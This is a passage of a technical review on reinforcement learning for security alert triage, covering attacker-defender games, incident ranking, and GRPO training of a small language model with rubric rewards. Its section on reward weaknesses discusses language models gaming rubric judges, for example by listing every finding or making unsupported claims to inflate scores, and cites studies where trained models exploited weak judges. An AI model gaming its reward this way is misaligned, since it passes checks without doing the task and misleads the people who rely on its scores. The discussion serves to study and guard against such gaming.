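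The training method, actor-critic learning, uses two networks. The actor outputs an allocation, and the critic predicts the total discounted reward that will follow from it. After each step, the algorithm uses the reward received to correct the critic's prediction, much as Q-learning does. It then uses the critic to find which small changes to the allocation would raise the predicted reward, and adjusts the actor towards making those changes. The attacker's agent learns in the same way with the opposite reward.

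In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) explain that double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact. Trained networks provide only approximate best responses, and with infinitely many possible policies the process might never finish. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, it stopped in fewer than 15 rounds, usually fewer than 10. This is encouraging but shows only that training found no better response, and a cleverer attacker might still find one.

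### What the experiments found

The traffic came from CICIDS2017, a public dataset recorded on a network of ten desktops and five attackers' laptops. Tong and colleagues ran it through Suricata to see which alerts each attack raised. Ten desktops produce few false alerts, so they multiplied the average number by 100 to imitate a larger network. The 91,800 false alerts are therefore an extrapolation, and a real network of that size might produce a different mix.

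Measured by the defender's expected loss, the learned policy did about 50% better than splitting the budget evenly, which did much better than using Suricata's own priorities. The learned policy also did better than both when the attacker spread its budget evenly or greedily chose the most damaging attacks without considering the risk of detection.

The defender has to estimate the attacker's budget, and Tong and colleagues tested how a wrong estimate affects its results. They trained the defender for an attacker budget of 120, then tested it against attackers with budgets of 60 or 180. Its results were only about 5% worse than with the right estimate.

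A second experiment used 284,807 credit card transactions and a fraud detector that the researchers trained themselves. The problem was small enough to test the two earlier game-theoretic methods, which could not handle the intrusion data. Against an attacker who plans ahead, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. But against the greedy attacker, RIO, the method from *Get Your Workload in Order*, beat the learned policy by 8% when the defender could inspect 10 alerts per period and by 13% when the defender could inspect 30.

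This is a reasonable tradeoff for protection against the worst case. An equilibrium policy limits what the cleverest attacker can gain and doesn't try to exploit a careless one. RIO's advantage depends on the attacker remaining careless. With the larger budget, an attacker who planned against RIO could make its results nearly 18% worse. A team that mostly faces crude, automated attacks might still prefer RIO if it is confident about who its attackers are.

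### What the model takes for granted

The first big assumption is that the defender knows the possible attacks and the alerts each one raises. Tong and colleagues learned this by replaying known attacks, which isn't possible for an attack nobody has seen. They also left out the dataset's distributed denial-of-service attack because it raised no alerts, so no way of dividing the inspections could have caught it.

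Even a defender that trains against an adaptive opponent can adapt only to moves that the simulator contains. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) examines what happens when attackers in a simulated company network gain new actions. Researchers had to know what the new actions were and train attackers to use them well before they could retrain the defender. The retrained defender did much better against the new attackers and remained robust against the old ones.

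The losses are also less certain than they look. Tong and colleagues based them on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale for the severity of software flaws. An infiltration of the network has a loss of 1.4, compared with 4.0 for a denial-of-service attack. For an organisation mainly worried about stolen data, that ranking is probably the wrong way round, and the policy would prioritise the wrong attacks. The 5% result doesn't address this problem because it concerns only the attacker's budget, and Tong and colleagues left errors in the other quantities to future work.

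The assumption that one inspected alert reveals the whole attack is the least realistic. Suppose an analyst recognises the attack in only one in five of its alerts. Ten inspections would then catch the brute-force attack about 26% of the time instead of 79%. At the pace Li and colleagues estimated, 1,000 inspections in half an hour would need more than 300 analysts working at once. The inspections in the game must therefore be very quick looks, the kind most likely to miss something. Such errors also worsen the reinforcement-learning policy's results in Kim and Dán's simulations.

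The game's equations also count only new alerts in each half hour, so leaving an alert uninspected has no effect on later periods. This makes the defender's problem close to a contextual bandit in which an opponent influences each situation. The game does not model a defender opening one alert, learning something and deciding what to look up next.

### Better training, same game

*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) kept the game and the double-oracle algorithm but changed how each side learns its best response. It uses soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, so the agent explores more. Soft actor-critic also trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

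On the intrusion data, the defender's loss was 20.75% lower than with Tong and colleagues' method when the defender had 500 inspections, 17.14% lower with 1,000 and 4.54% lower with 1,500. The largest improvement, 30%, came when the defender had overestimated the attacker's budget. The gains probably shrink as the defender's budget grows because a defender who can inspect more alerts loses less by dividing the inspections badly.

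These results suggest that the original best responses were some way from optimal. They are harder to interpret as a measure of security, because both methods train an attacker as well as a defender, and a lower loss could partly reflect a weaker attacker. Chavali and colleagues do not describe testing both defences against the same attacker. They also keep the assumptions of known attacks, known losses and perfect inspections.

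Later work covers larger networks and other kinds of defence. *CyGym* (2025) applies double oracle to a simulated network in which both sides act on individual devices, for example by attacking them or changing their settings. Lanier and Vorobeychik extended this approach to 10,000 devices by training a second, simpler model to pick out the few devices worth considering at each step (four in the largest network). Their method achieved the highest average payoff at every network size, but each figure is based on only two training runs. This work shows that the algorithm can scale, but the defender in these simulations protects devices rather than choosing which alerts to read.

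### Triage without an opponent

Most alert-ranking systems, including the one in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* by Sahay and colleagues, do not model an attacker who reacts. In that system, a reinforcement-learning agent decides whether to contain or allow each five minutes of network traffic. The system multiplies that decision (1 or 0) by the traffic's anomaly score to set the priority for the language model. The agent's "two layers" are hidden layers of 64 units each in its neural network, not stages of triage.

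The agent trains on labelled traffic, and its reward depends on whether its decision matches the label. The study compared four versions of the reward. On simulated traffic, a version that penalised missed attacks more than false alarms had a recall of 0.998 and a precision of 0.636. One that penalised false alarms more had a precision of 0.976 but a recall of only 0.495, so it missed about half of the malicious traffic. On a public dataset, however, the version that penalised false alarms more had the highest recall of the four, 0.873, so changing the penalties does not always move the agent's behaviour in the intended direction.

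The simulated attacks were network scans and floods of traffic from a single machine, and they did not change in response to the agent's policy during training. The agent's input also included information about source addresses, so it could have learned partly to recognise that machine. An attacker who switched to another address would then be harder to detect. The agent also had no inspection budget, so it never had to give up one lead to pursue another.

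Microsoft's system works on a much larger scale and uses no reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes how it ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, for tens of thousands of organisations. The system adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. It treats each incident as a collection of components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and whether an important machine is involved. Rare components add more to the score, and each repeat of a component adds less than the one before.

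The system measures a component's rarity by counting how many incidents from the previous 30 days contain it, without using analysts' verdicts. The component's weight is the natural logarithm of (N + 1) ÷ (n + 1), where N is the number of incidents and n is the number that contain the component. In a million incidents, a component that appears in 100 has a weight of 9.2, while one that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Security experts then adjust the weights by hand, mostly to lower those of rare but unimportant components. The software can also adjust weights using customers' feedback, but Microsoft has not turned that feature on.

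Freitas and colleagues asked experts to rank the incidents of 1,000 organisations without seeing the system's scores. The system's ten highest-ranked incidents matched the experts' choices 92.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for sorting by severity. Plain BM25 reached 78.6%, and adding only the experts' adjustments raised that to 90.3%, so most of the improvement over BM25 came from human knowledge. These results are much stronger evidence of practical value than a simulated game can provide, but they measure agreement with experts about what looks urgent, not whether anyone found more attacks.

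The system does not model an attacker who reacts, but Freitas and colleagues discuss the risk. An attacker could avoid components with high weights, or flood the system with a rare component to make it look common. The logarithm limits the effect of flooding, since raising the 100 appearances in the example to 10,000 would only halve the weight. Avoidance seems the bigger danger because the ranking involves no randomness. Microsoft keeps the experts' adjustments secret, monitors changes in the components and recalculates scores as new evidence arrives. These measures make the ranking harder to exploit, but an attack that reliably gets a low score will still stay low in the queue.

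A team could keep such a ranking and reserve some inspections for random draws, but the chance of catching an attack depends on which alerts the team draws from. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, 100 inspections spread at random over all the alerts would catch the web attack less than 1% of the time, compared with about 32% if all 100 were drawn from the attack's own alert type.

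## Training a language model to choose the next question

The alert game and Microsoft's ranking help decide which alerts an analyst should open. Someone then has to investigate the alert, and each answer affects which question is worth asking next. A language model can write any question, but it is hard to design a reward that teaches it to ask good ones. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues tried to do this for alert triage, using a small language model and a ranked list of things worth finding out.

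### Why a verdict label is not enough

Datasets for alert triage usually have one label per alert, malicious or benign. Suppose an alert reports a burst of connections to one service, which could be a coordinated attack or ordinary demand. One agent asks whether all the sources started sending at the same moment, learns that they did and correctly reports an attack. Another asks for the alert's timestamp, learns nothing useful and guesses correctly. A reward based only on the label gives both agents the same score. If a third agent asks the same useful question as the first but misreads the answer and reports the wrong label, the reward penalizes everything it did, including asking the question.

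Badly chosen questions can lead an agent to miss an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five common designs for a language-model agent, all without extra training, on 1,247 alerts. When the agents' searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though a better search might have found the attack.

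Zloof and colleagues score a question by what it is meant to find out, without running it. A trainer could instead measure a question's value by continuing the investigation from that point and checking the verdict. But training in I2C-GRPO covers 1,536 decision points with eight candidate actions at each, so this would take 12,288 investigations, each involving several language models. A single verdict per question would also be a very noisy measure. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a test for AI investigators, runs the agent's queries on a database and can give partial credit for intermediate answers because it already has those answers.

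### Building a ranked list of findings

The researchers prepare the lists once, before training starts:

1. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, investigates the training alerts with three helper models. One helper collects background on the alert, one answers questions from recorded traffic and a database of hosts and earlier alerts, and one reviews each proposed verdict and can reject it.
2. The researchers cut each recorded investigation just before each decision. This gives them the 1,536 decision points.
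3. Three larger models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) read each unfinished investigation and propose next actions. A proposal can be a question, such as "Was the vulnerable service exploited?", or a decision to conclude.
4. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, works out which findings the proposals target and merges duplicates. For example, a question about a host's communications may target the finding that it exchanged traffic with a compromised machine.
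5. A panel of three models ranks the findings by importance. The researchers average the ranks and keep the resulting list fixed during training.

Nobody checks the findings against what happened in the attack. Each list contains what strong language models select as worth finding out at that point, so the reward is a proxy for a good question and has any blind spots those models share.

### Scoring a question without running it

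The model in training is Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. It reads an unfinished investigation and writes eight candidate next actions, each with some reasoning. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that serves as the judge, picks out the findings each candidate targets and matches them to the ranked list. The reward for findings is the candidate's weighted coverage of the list:

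r = Σ Mₖ wₖᶻ ÷ Σ wₖᶻ, where wₖ = K + 1 − k

K is the number of findings on the list, and k is a finding's rank, where 1 is the most important. Mₖ is 1 if the candidate targets finding k and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over the whole list. The exponent z controls how much weight the top-ranked findings get.

With ten findings, the weights run from 10 down to 1 before the exponent is applied. The table compares a question that hits only the top finding with one that hits the three lowest.

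| Weighting | Top finding only | Three lowest findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal (z = 0) | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10 | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| Linear (z = 1) | 10 ÷ 55 = 0.18 | 6 ÷ 55 = 0.11 |
| Quadratic (z = 2) | 100 ÷ 385 = 0.26 | 14 ÷ 385 = 0.04 |

The researchers chose quadratic weights, which strongly favour the important question, whereas equal weights favour the one that covers more minor details. Under quadratic weights, the six lowest-ranked findings together would earn 0.24, less than the top finding alone.

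The candidate also earns 0.05 for following the required format and 0.2 for asking a question instead of giving a verdict. A correct verdict earns nothing extra. The question bonus is almost as large as the reward for the second finding on a list of ten (0.21), so the model has a substantial incentive to keep investigating.

### How GRPO uses the scores

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics. The actor-critic methods used in the alert game need a critic, which for a language model is typically about as large as the model itself. The critic is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. GRPO drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt with each other. Each answer's advantage is:

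Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ (std(r) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the total reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The next table shows this calculation for a group of four answers, using the ten-finding list and quadratic weights.

| Candidate | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question that targets the top finding | 0.51 | 1.44 |
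| Question that targets the three lowest findings | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Question that targets nothing on the list | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Verdict that mentions nothing on the list | 0.05 | −1.37 |

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. To keep each update small, the algorithm gives no extra credit for moving the probability of a word (or part of a word) more than about 20% in the intended direction. DeepSeekMath also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, a common safeguard against exploiting a flawed reward. Zloof and colleagues switched this penalty off.

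Dividing by the standard deviation partly undoes the quadratic weighting. Suppose three of the four candidates earn 0.25 and the fourth earns more because it hits something on the list. The fourth candidate's advantage is 1.73 whether it hits the top finding or the three lowest, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the difference between its reward and the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the division inflates advantages in groups where almost all answers score the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division. The fourth candidate's advantage would then be 0.19 for the top finding and 0.03 for the three lowest, so the weights would still affect the advantage.

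If all the candidates earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. DAPO, another variant, drops such groups (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

The division can also magnify the judge's inconsistency. When Zloof and colleagues had Gemma score saved responses 20 times each, the reward for the same response had an average standard deviation of 0.053. That is more than the 0.04 reward for a question that hits the three lowest of ten findings. If the candidates in a group are about equally good, GRPO can turn this random variation into large advantages. The three other models they tested were much less consistent, with standard deviations between 0.146 and 0.295, but Gemma's consistency doesn't show that its matches were correct.

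### Results on five test sets

The training alerts come from DARPA 2000, a recording of staged attacks on a test network. One of the five test sets contains other DARPA alerts, some from the same attack campaign and some from a second one. The other four come from laboratory recordings made in 2018 and 2019. Two of these cover distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, one covers the Ares botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and one covers an infiltration. In every set, 20% of the alerts are malicious.

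The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An agent that flagged every alert in these tests would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, which is a useful minimum for comparison.

The table gives averages over three runs. In the one-step column, the trained model has the same initial evidence but must give its verdict without follow-up questions or a reviewer. The last two columns describe the trained model's full investigations.

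| Test set | GPT-5-mini, F1 | Trained model, one step, F1 | Trained model, full, F1 | Recall | Harmless alerts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DARPA 2000 | 0.720 | 0.637 | 0.896 | 95.6% | 4.44% |
| DDoS 2018 | 0.701 | 0.663 | 0.869 | 86.3% | 3.15% |
| DDoS 2019 | 0.715 | 0.647 | 0.854 | 84.7% | 3.42% |
| Ares botnet | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 82.4% | 2.20% |
| Infiltration | 0.594 | 0.515 | 0.731 | 65.5% | 3.42% |

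On the 2018 DDoS set, the trained model found about 345 of the 400 malicious alerts and wrongly flagged about 50 of the 1,600 harmless ones. GPT-5-mini, with the same helpers, found 304 and wrongly flagged about 164. The trained model's results are good for such a small model, especially since its F1 before training was 0.236, lower than the score from flagging every alert.

Outside the DARPA data, full investigations helped most on the infiltration set, where they raised the number of malicious alerts found from 87 to 131 out of 200 but still missed about a third. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the follow-up questions from that of the reviewer. It may also be slightly unfair to the one-step version, because the reward had trained the model to ask questions.

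Training seems to have improved more than the model's choice of questions. On the 2018 DDoS set, the untrained model scored 0.236 with a full investigation, while the trained one scored 0.663 without asking any questions. Training may have taught the model which evidence matters in an alert, since the reward also credits findings mentioned in its reasoning.

Zloof and colleagues also tried other ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same decision points. Training it to imitate the larger models' actions gave an F1 of 0.609 on the 2018 DDoS set. Training it on a judge's single overall score for each action gave 0.734, so splitting the judgment into ranked findings appears to help. In another version, GPT-5-mini was the only model proposing actions for the lists. The small model scored 0.789, compared with 0.701 for GPT-5-mini. A small model can apparently outperform the model whose suggestions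 it learned from, although other models still extracted, ranked and matched the findings.

### Removing parts of the reward

The ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of the method, are the most informative results in the paper. These are for the 2018 DDoS set:

| Version | F1 | Recall | Harmless alerts flagged | Average steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full reward | 0.869 | 86.3% | 3.15% | 3.70 |
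| Equal weights | 0.810 | 80.5% | 4.56% | 3.77 |
| Random order of findings | 0.795 | 78.7% | 4.85% | 4.03 |
| No question bonus | 0.769 | 87.5% | 10.08% | 3.10 |
| Reversed order of findings | 0.749 | 73.8% | 5.77% | 4.27 |
| No reward for findings | 0.308 | 50.0% | 43.92% | 4.47 |
| Before training | 0.236 | 45.5% | 60.10% | 1.97 |

Without the reward for findings, the model earned points only for correct formatting and for asking any question at all. Its investigations became more than twice as long as before training, but its verdicts were still worse than flagging every alert. This makes sense because once all eight candidates are well-formed questions, they all earn 0.25, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. A team that judged thoroughness by the number of steps would have ranked this agent first in the table.

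The question bonus was useful when combined with the reward for findings. Removing it shortened the investigations and raised the share of harmless alerts flagged from 3.15% to 10.08%. Without it, the model caught about five more malicious alerts but raised about 111 more false alarms, so the extra questions mainly helped to clear harmless activity on this set. On the infiltration set, recall fell from 65.5% to 58.0% without the bonus, so the questions also helped to find attacks. The researchers did not test other bonus sizes, so 0.2 may not be the best value.

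Having the list of findings mattered more than its order. Reversing the order gave the most credit for the least important findings, but the model still scored 0.749, about four fifths of the way from 0.308 to 0.869. Quadratic weights beat equal weights on all five sets, by 3.1 to 5.8 percentage points, but the evidence is fairly weak because there were only three training runs. On the 2018 DDoS set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference starts at just 0.09 points.

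### Weaknesses of the reward and the tests

Unsupported claims can earn credit because the judge matches findings mentioned in a candidate's reasoning even if there is no evidence for them. Irrelevant findings carry no penalty. A candidate that mentioned all ten findings would get the full score of 1.0, compared with 0.26 for a focused question about the most important one. Zloof and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track the number of findings per candidate or the length of the reasoning, so it's unclear whether the model learned to raise its score this way.

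Similar rewards have led to such behaviour in other fields. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train models on medical and scientific questions, with a checklist for each question. With a weak judge, the share of newly earned medical credits that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typical errors included crediting claims the answer never made and text that was merely on topic. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

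*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in models from the Qwen3 family, which includes Qwen3-4B. In one medical experiment, the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after 240 steps and then declined. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each step made the decline smaller. This remedy could easily be added to I2C-GRPO, provided that all candidates in a group are still scored on the same items.

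The problem may be milder in I2C-GRPO because the model went through the training data only once and the tests compared its verdicts with true labels instead of using the judge again. Exploiting the judge can't by itself explain the higher F1, but it could still have limited the improvement, and longer training might make the exploitation worse.

The reward also gives the model no incentive to stop investigating. Unlike in the login example, every question earns a bonus and carries no penalty, and an investigation ends only when the reviewer accepts a verdict, with no limit on the number of steps. The reward doesn't penalize missed attacks or false alarms either, so a team that considers missed attacks much worse can't penalize them more heavily. Adding verdicts to the reward would not necessarily solve this, since GRPO made a model dismiss more attacks in an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning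 in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026).

The test data are old laboratory recordings, and Zloof and colleagues warn that the models may recognise these well-known datasets or rely on attack signatures visible in the alerts. The 20% share of malicious alerts is also about 2,000 times the 0.01% share cited earlier for true attacks at a working SOC. If the error rates from the 2018 DDoS set held there, 100,000 alerts containing ten attacks would produce about 3,150 false alarms and eight or nine detections. Analysts would have to open roughly 365 flagged alerts for each attack found, compared with about 1,350 at GPT-5-mini's error rates. Training would therefore save a lot of work, but analysts would still have far too many alerts to check.

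### Choosing questions without training

Other systems improve the choice of questions through instructions alone. SherAgent, an investigation tool that Li and colleagues built at a major internet company, gives an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, detailed prompts and database query templates. It does not train the model further, through reinforcement learning or otherwise. It also does a different job from triage, working backwards from an alert to find how the attacker got in.

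SherAgent keeps a tree of what it has found, with each branch marked as new, under investigation or finished. After each query, the model selects up to three related events that seem most likely to advance the investigation. If a query returns nothing, the model follows written rules for broadening it. In one case, the trail led from a malicious script to a renamed text file whose origin was missing from the results. Searching without the file extension didn't help, but searching for the parent folder revealed the downloaded archive that had contained the file. The prompts define the investigation as over when the evidence matches a known type of entry, such as a file download, or when no branches remain, which the system records as a failure.

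SherAgent found the correct entry point 92.2% of the time on 175 cases selected for testing, 125 of which had gaps in the logs. The company's earlier language-model tool found it 61.1% of the time. With three other language models, SherAgent's success rate was between 85.1% and 91.4%, while the earlier tool did not exceed 61.1% with any of the four models. This is good evidence that the gain came mainly from the procedure rather than from a particular model.

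*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports a similarly large gain from prompting in alert triage. In its system, AIDA, one agent plans the searches and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a separate judge requires stronger evidence before dismissing an alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the five simpler designs each missed at least 40.4%. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the test came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would give an F1 of 0.989, slightly better than AIDA's 0.958. Nobody would know to do this in advance, but because it works so well here, the test is a poor guide to performance on more varied attacks.

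None of these studies compares a trained questioner with a carefully prompted one on the same cases. I2C-GRPO shows that training can make a very small model useful, which could reduce running costs, but the model relies on three helpers that each use a 35-billion-parameter model. A fairer test of the training would give the untrained Qwen3-4B the same helpers and a well-written investigation guide, then measure how much of the gap between it and the trained model remains.

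## Where the reward comes from and what it leaves out

*I2C-GRPO* takes its reward from ranked checklists written by language models. Other researchers use a simulator's ground truth, a program that checks answers, or human analysts' verdicts. None of these directly measures the harm intrusions cause, so each is a proxy with its own flaws.

### The known truth of a simulator

A simulator is the most convenient source of reward. The program that launches the attacks also records them, so it can score every decision immediately, including a decision to dismiss a lead without investigating it. Recordings of staged attacks are nearly as convenient, because the people who staged the attacks know when they ran them.

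An agent earns no reward for noticing a technique that the simulator doesn't contain. The labels in recordings can also be wrong. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, tested a triage system on a public collection of 2.66 million alerts from eight test networks. Some events outside the attack periods were labeled malicious, so the researchers relabeled them as harmless. They could do this because they had the attack schedule, which defenders don't have for real intrusions.

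### Answers that a program can check

Some security questions have a correct answer in a public catalogue. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) turns 16 kinds of these questions into training tasks for language models. In one example, the model reads a description of software that can write outside its allotted memory because a check is missing, and the correct answer is CWE-787, the catalogue number for that type of flaw. In other tasks, the model has to identify which attack technique a detection rule covers, or which group of attackers typically behaves in a given way.

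A program extracts the model's answer and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Some tasks require an exact match, while others give partial credit, for example when a list of countermeasures overlaps with the correct list. No person or judge model scores the answer, so persuasive writing can't earn extra reward.

The reward can be too sparse to learn from. GRPO training samples eight answers to each question. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight answers will be wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If they all earn 0, that question provides no training signal. Such failures are likely when the model has to pick a rarely used label from a catalogue of 944 flaw types.

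Alam and colleagues' remedy, MinervaRL, gives a slowly updated copy of the model the correct answer and prompts it for a short line of reasoning that leads to that answer. Filters remove reasoning that is poor or reveals that the answer was provided. MinervaRL then trains the main model to produce the remaining examples from the original question alone.

Across four small open models and 12 benchmarks, the average score rose from 36.7 before training to 48.2 with ordinary GRPO and 52.5 with MinervaRL. Most of the gain therefore came from the checkable reward. The additional gain from MinervaRL ranged from 0.4 to 6.4 points by model. With only one training run per model, the smallest of these differences may well be due to chance.

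The checker can confirm that a model named a technique correctly, but not that anyone used the technique against a particular organisation, because no catalogue records whether a given machine has an intruder. This kind of reward is therefore better suited to preparing a hunt than to judging its result. For example, it could train a model to turn a threat report into a list of techniques to search for. Even this preparation is far from solved. After training, the best of the four models identified the technique in an attack scenario 48.4% of the time, up from 17.4% before.

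### The judgement of another model

A language model can grade work that has no single correct answer, such as a written explanation. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write detection rules, combines a judge model with program checks. It scores the work at five checkpoints and gives 65% of the total weight to a comparison with ground truth. One of the smaller checks, worth 7.5%, compares the agent's list of attack techniques with the correct list, dividing the number of techniques in both lists by the number in either. An agent that names four techniques, three of them from a correct list of five, scores 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 on this check, whatever score the judge gives its rule.

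How far to trust a model used as a judge depends partly on how well people agree when they grade the same work. Alam and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade 100 answers for their writing, use of evidence and use of security concepts, then compared its grades with those of two people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.63 between GPT-5.2 and the average of the two people's grades, and 0.65 between the two people. GPT-5.2 was about as reliable as another person, but on a task where people disagree fairly often.

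A judge that grades an investigation also reads only the evidence the agent collected. If the agent never queried the server where the intruder was, a clear and well-argued verdict of "harmless" could still get a high grade.

### Analysts' verdicts

SOC analysts produce verdicts every day as part of their normal work. The system that Turcotte and colleagues built for the security company Sophos learns from these verdicts, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. It estimates how likely an analyst is to add an alert to an investigation, and closes alerts with a low score. In six months of live use, it handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36% based on a sample of closed alerts that people reviewed.

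The main argument for learning from analysts is that they know the context. The same alert may be routine on a network where a security scanner is always running and suspicious on a quieter one. In the Sophos model, the most influential input was how often analysts had recently investigated that category of alert for that customer. A simulator is unlikely to contain this local knowledge. Analysts are also quick, taking between 1 and 16 minutes to triage most alerts at Sophos.

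A verdict records only what an analyst concluded, which may be wrong. Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts who felt their judgement got worse under a constant stream of false alarms. Some cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, and an agent trained on their decisions would learn to suppress them too.

If the reward is agreement with analysts, training favours an agent that copies their mistakes over one that gets every lead right. Suppose analysts open 1,000 leads, 50 of which are real attacks. They miss 10 of the attacks and wrongly flag 10 harmless leads. An agent that gets every lead right would agree with them 98% of the time, while one that copies all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time.

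At Sophos, most alerts that the system wrongly closed belonged to incidents that also raised other alerts, which it handled correctly. It missed two incidents altogether, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both misses to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. They suggest giving more weight to verdicts from experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts agree on. This should reduce careless errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all the analysts make.

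The argument from context is also weaker when a company outsources its monitoring. Turcotte and colleagues point out that analysts who switch between many customers' networks often don't know how each business works.

### Leads that nobody opens

The Sophos training data contained 474,034 alerts, and analysts had added 161,886 of them to an investigation. The company labels an alert as harmless as soon as an analyst decides not to investigate it. Most of the labels therefore reflect a decision not to look further, which is weaker evidence that an alert is harmless than an investigation that found nothing.

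A hunter can learn whether a lead is malicious only by opening it. This is a version of the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is known only for some decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan.

Suppose type A leads are malicious 3% of the time and type B leads 5%, but the agent doesn't know these rates. It has a long record for A, which puts the rate at about 3%, and no record for B. It then opens ten type B leads and finds nothing malicious, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it now estimates B's rate at 0%.

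A greedy agent always chooses the type with the best record, so it goes back to A and never investigates B again. B leads are more likely to be attacks, but the agent's estimate for B stays at 0% because it collects no new evidence. Over the next 1,000 leads, the agent finds about 30 attacks instead of 50. These results match its prediction of 3%, so it can't detect the mistake from its data.

The opposite error, overrating B, tends to correct itself because the agent keeps opening B and soon sees the rate fall. The agent stops getting evidence about a type only when it underrates that type.

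The standard remedy is exploration. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of methods that learn from a stream of data, treats exploration as a central part of such problems. In the simplest version, the agent makes a fixed share of its choices at random.

Suppose a team opens 1,000 leads a month at 15 minutes each and reserves 50 of them for type B, without knowing beforehand whether type B contains any attacks. The team spends 12.5 hours on those 50 leads and finds 2.5 attacks on average, so the agent should eventually correct its mistake about type B. If type B had no attacks, the team would find nothing in those hours, whereas 50 more type A leads would have yielded an average of 1.5 attacks.

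Trying each type for longer before judging it also helps. After 100 openings of B, which take 25 hours, the chance that its observed rate is below 3% is about 12%. But these rates are optimistic. If only 0.01% of a type's leads are malicious, a team would need about 46,000 openings, or roughly 11,500 hours, to have a 99% chance of finding at least one attack. That is more than five years of one analyst's work. For attacks this rare, random exploration isn't enough, so the team has to rely on what it knows about similar leads.

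### Late truth, empty hunts and the price of an error

In that example, opening a lead revealed whether there was an intruder, but a real hunter can open the right lead and still miss the intruder. The agent then gets the reward for a correct closure when it should get a penalty.

Suppose an agent closes a lead in January and someone discovers the intruder in June. At 300 alerts a day, the agent has made about 45,000 other decisions in the meantime. If the penalty arrives as part of June's rewards, the agent has almost no chance of connecting it with the right decision. The team can trace the intrusion back, correct the January label and retrain the agent if it kept a record of what the agent knew at the time. Until the team does this, every round of training treats the closure as correct, and training will continue to do so if nobody finds the intruder.

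Hunts that find nothing are even harder to score. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is present. One hunt would find 80% of intruders and another only 20%, and neither raises false alarms. If the first hunt finds nothing, the chance of an intruder falls to 2.2%, compared with 8.2% if the second finds nothing. The first hunt gives much better evidence that no intruder is present, but a reward based on intruders found gives both hunts 0. If the reward also penalizes each query, the first hunt scores worse when its thoroughness takes more queries. A designer could instead reward the reduction in probability, but would need to know each hunt's recall, which is seldom possible on a live network.

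Finally, someone has to decide how much worse a missed intrusion is than a wasted investigation. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM report that puts the average cost of a data breach in 2024 at $4.88 million. If opening an alert costs $20 of an analyst's time, the average breach costs 244,000 times as much.

Counting the full cost of an average breach as the saving from investigating a real attack overstates the saving, because many attacks never lead to a breach that costly and an investigation may not prevent the whole loss. With that assumption, the expected saving would be $488 per alert even if only 0.01% of alerts belonged to real attacks, which would justify opening every alert. Nobody knows how often opening an alert prevents such a breach, but if it did so in only one real attack out of 100, the expected saving would be $4.88 per alert and opening every alert would lose money.

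### L2DHF: learning when to ask an analyst

The reward values matter a great deal in a system that decides when an analyst should check its work. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, L2DHF, or "learning to defer with human feedback". Four conventional classifiers together give each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. A reinforcement-learning agent then either accepts the priority or defers the alert to an analyst, who can correct the priority.

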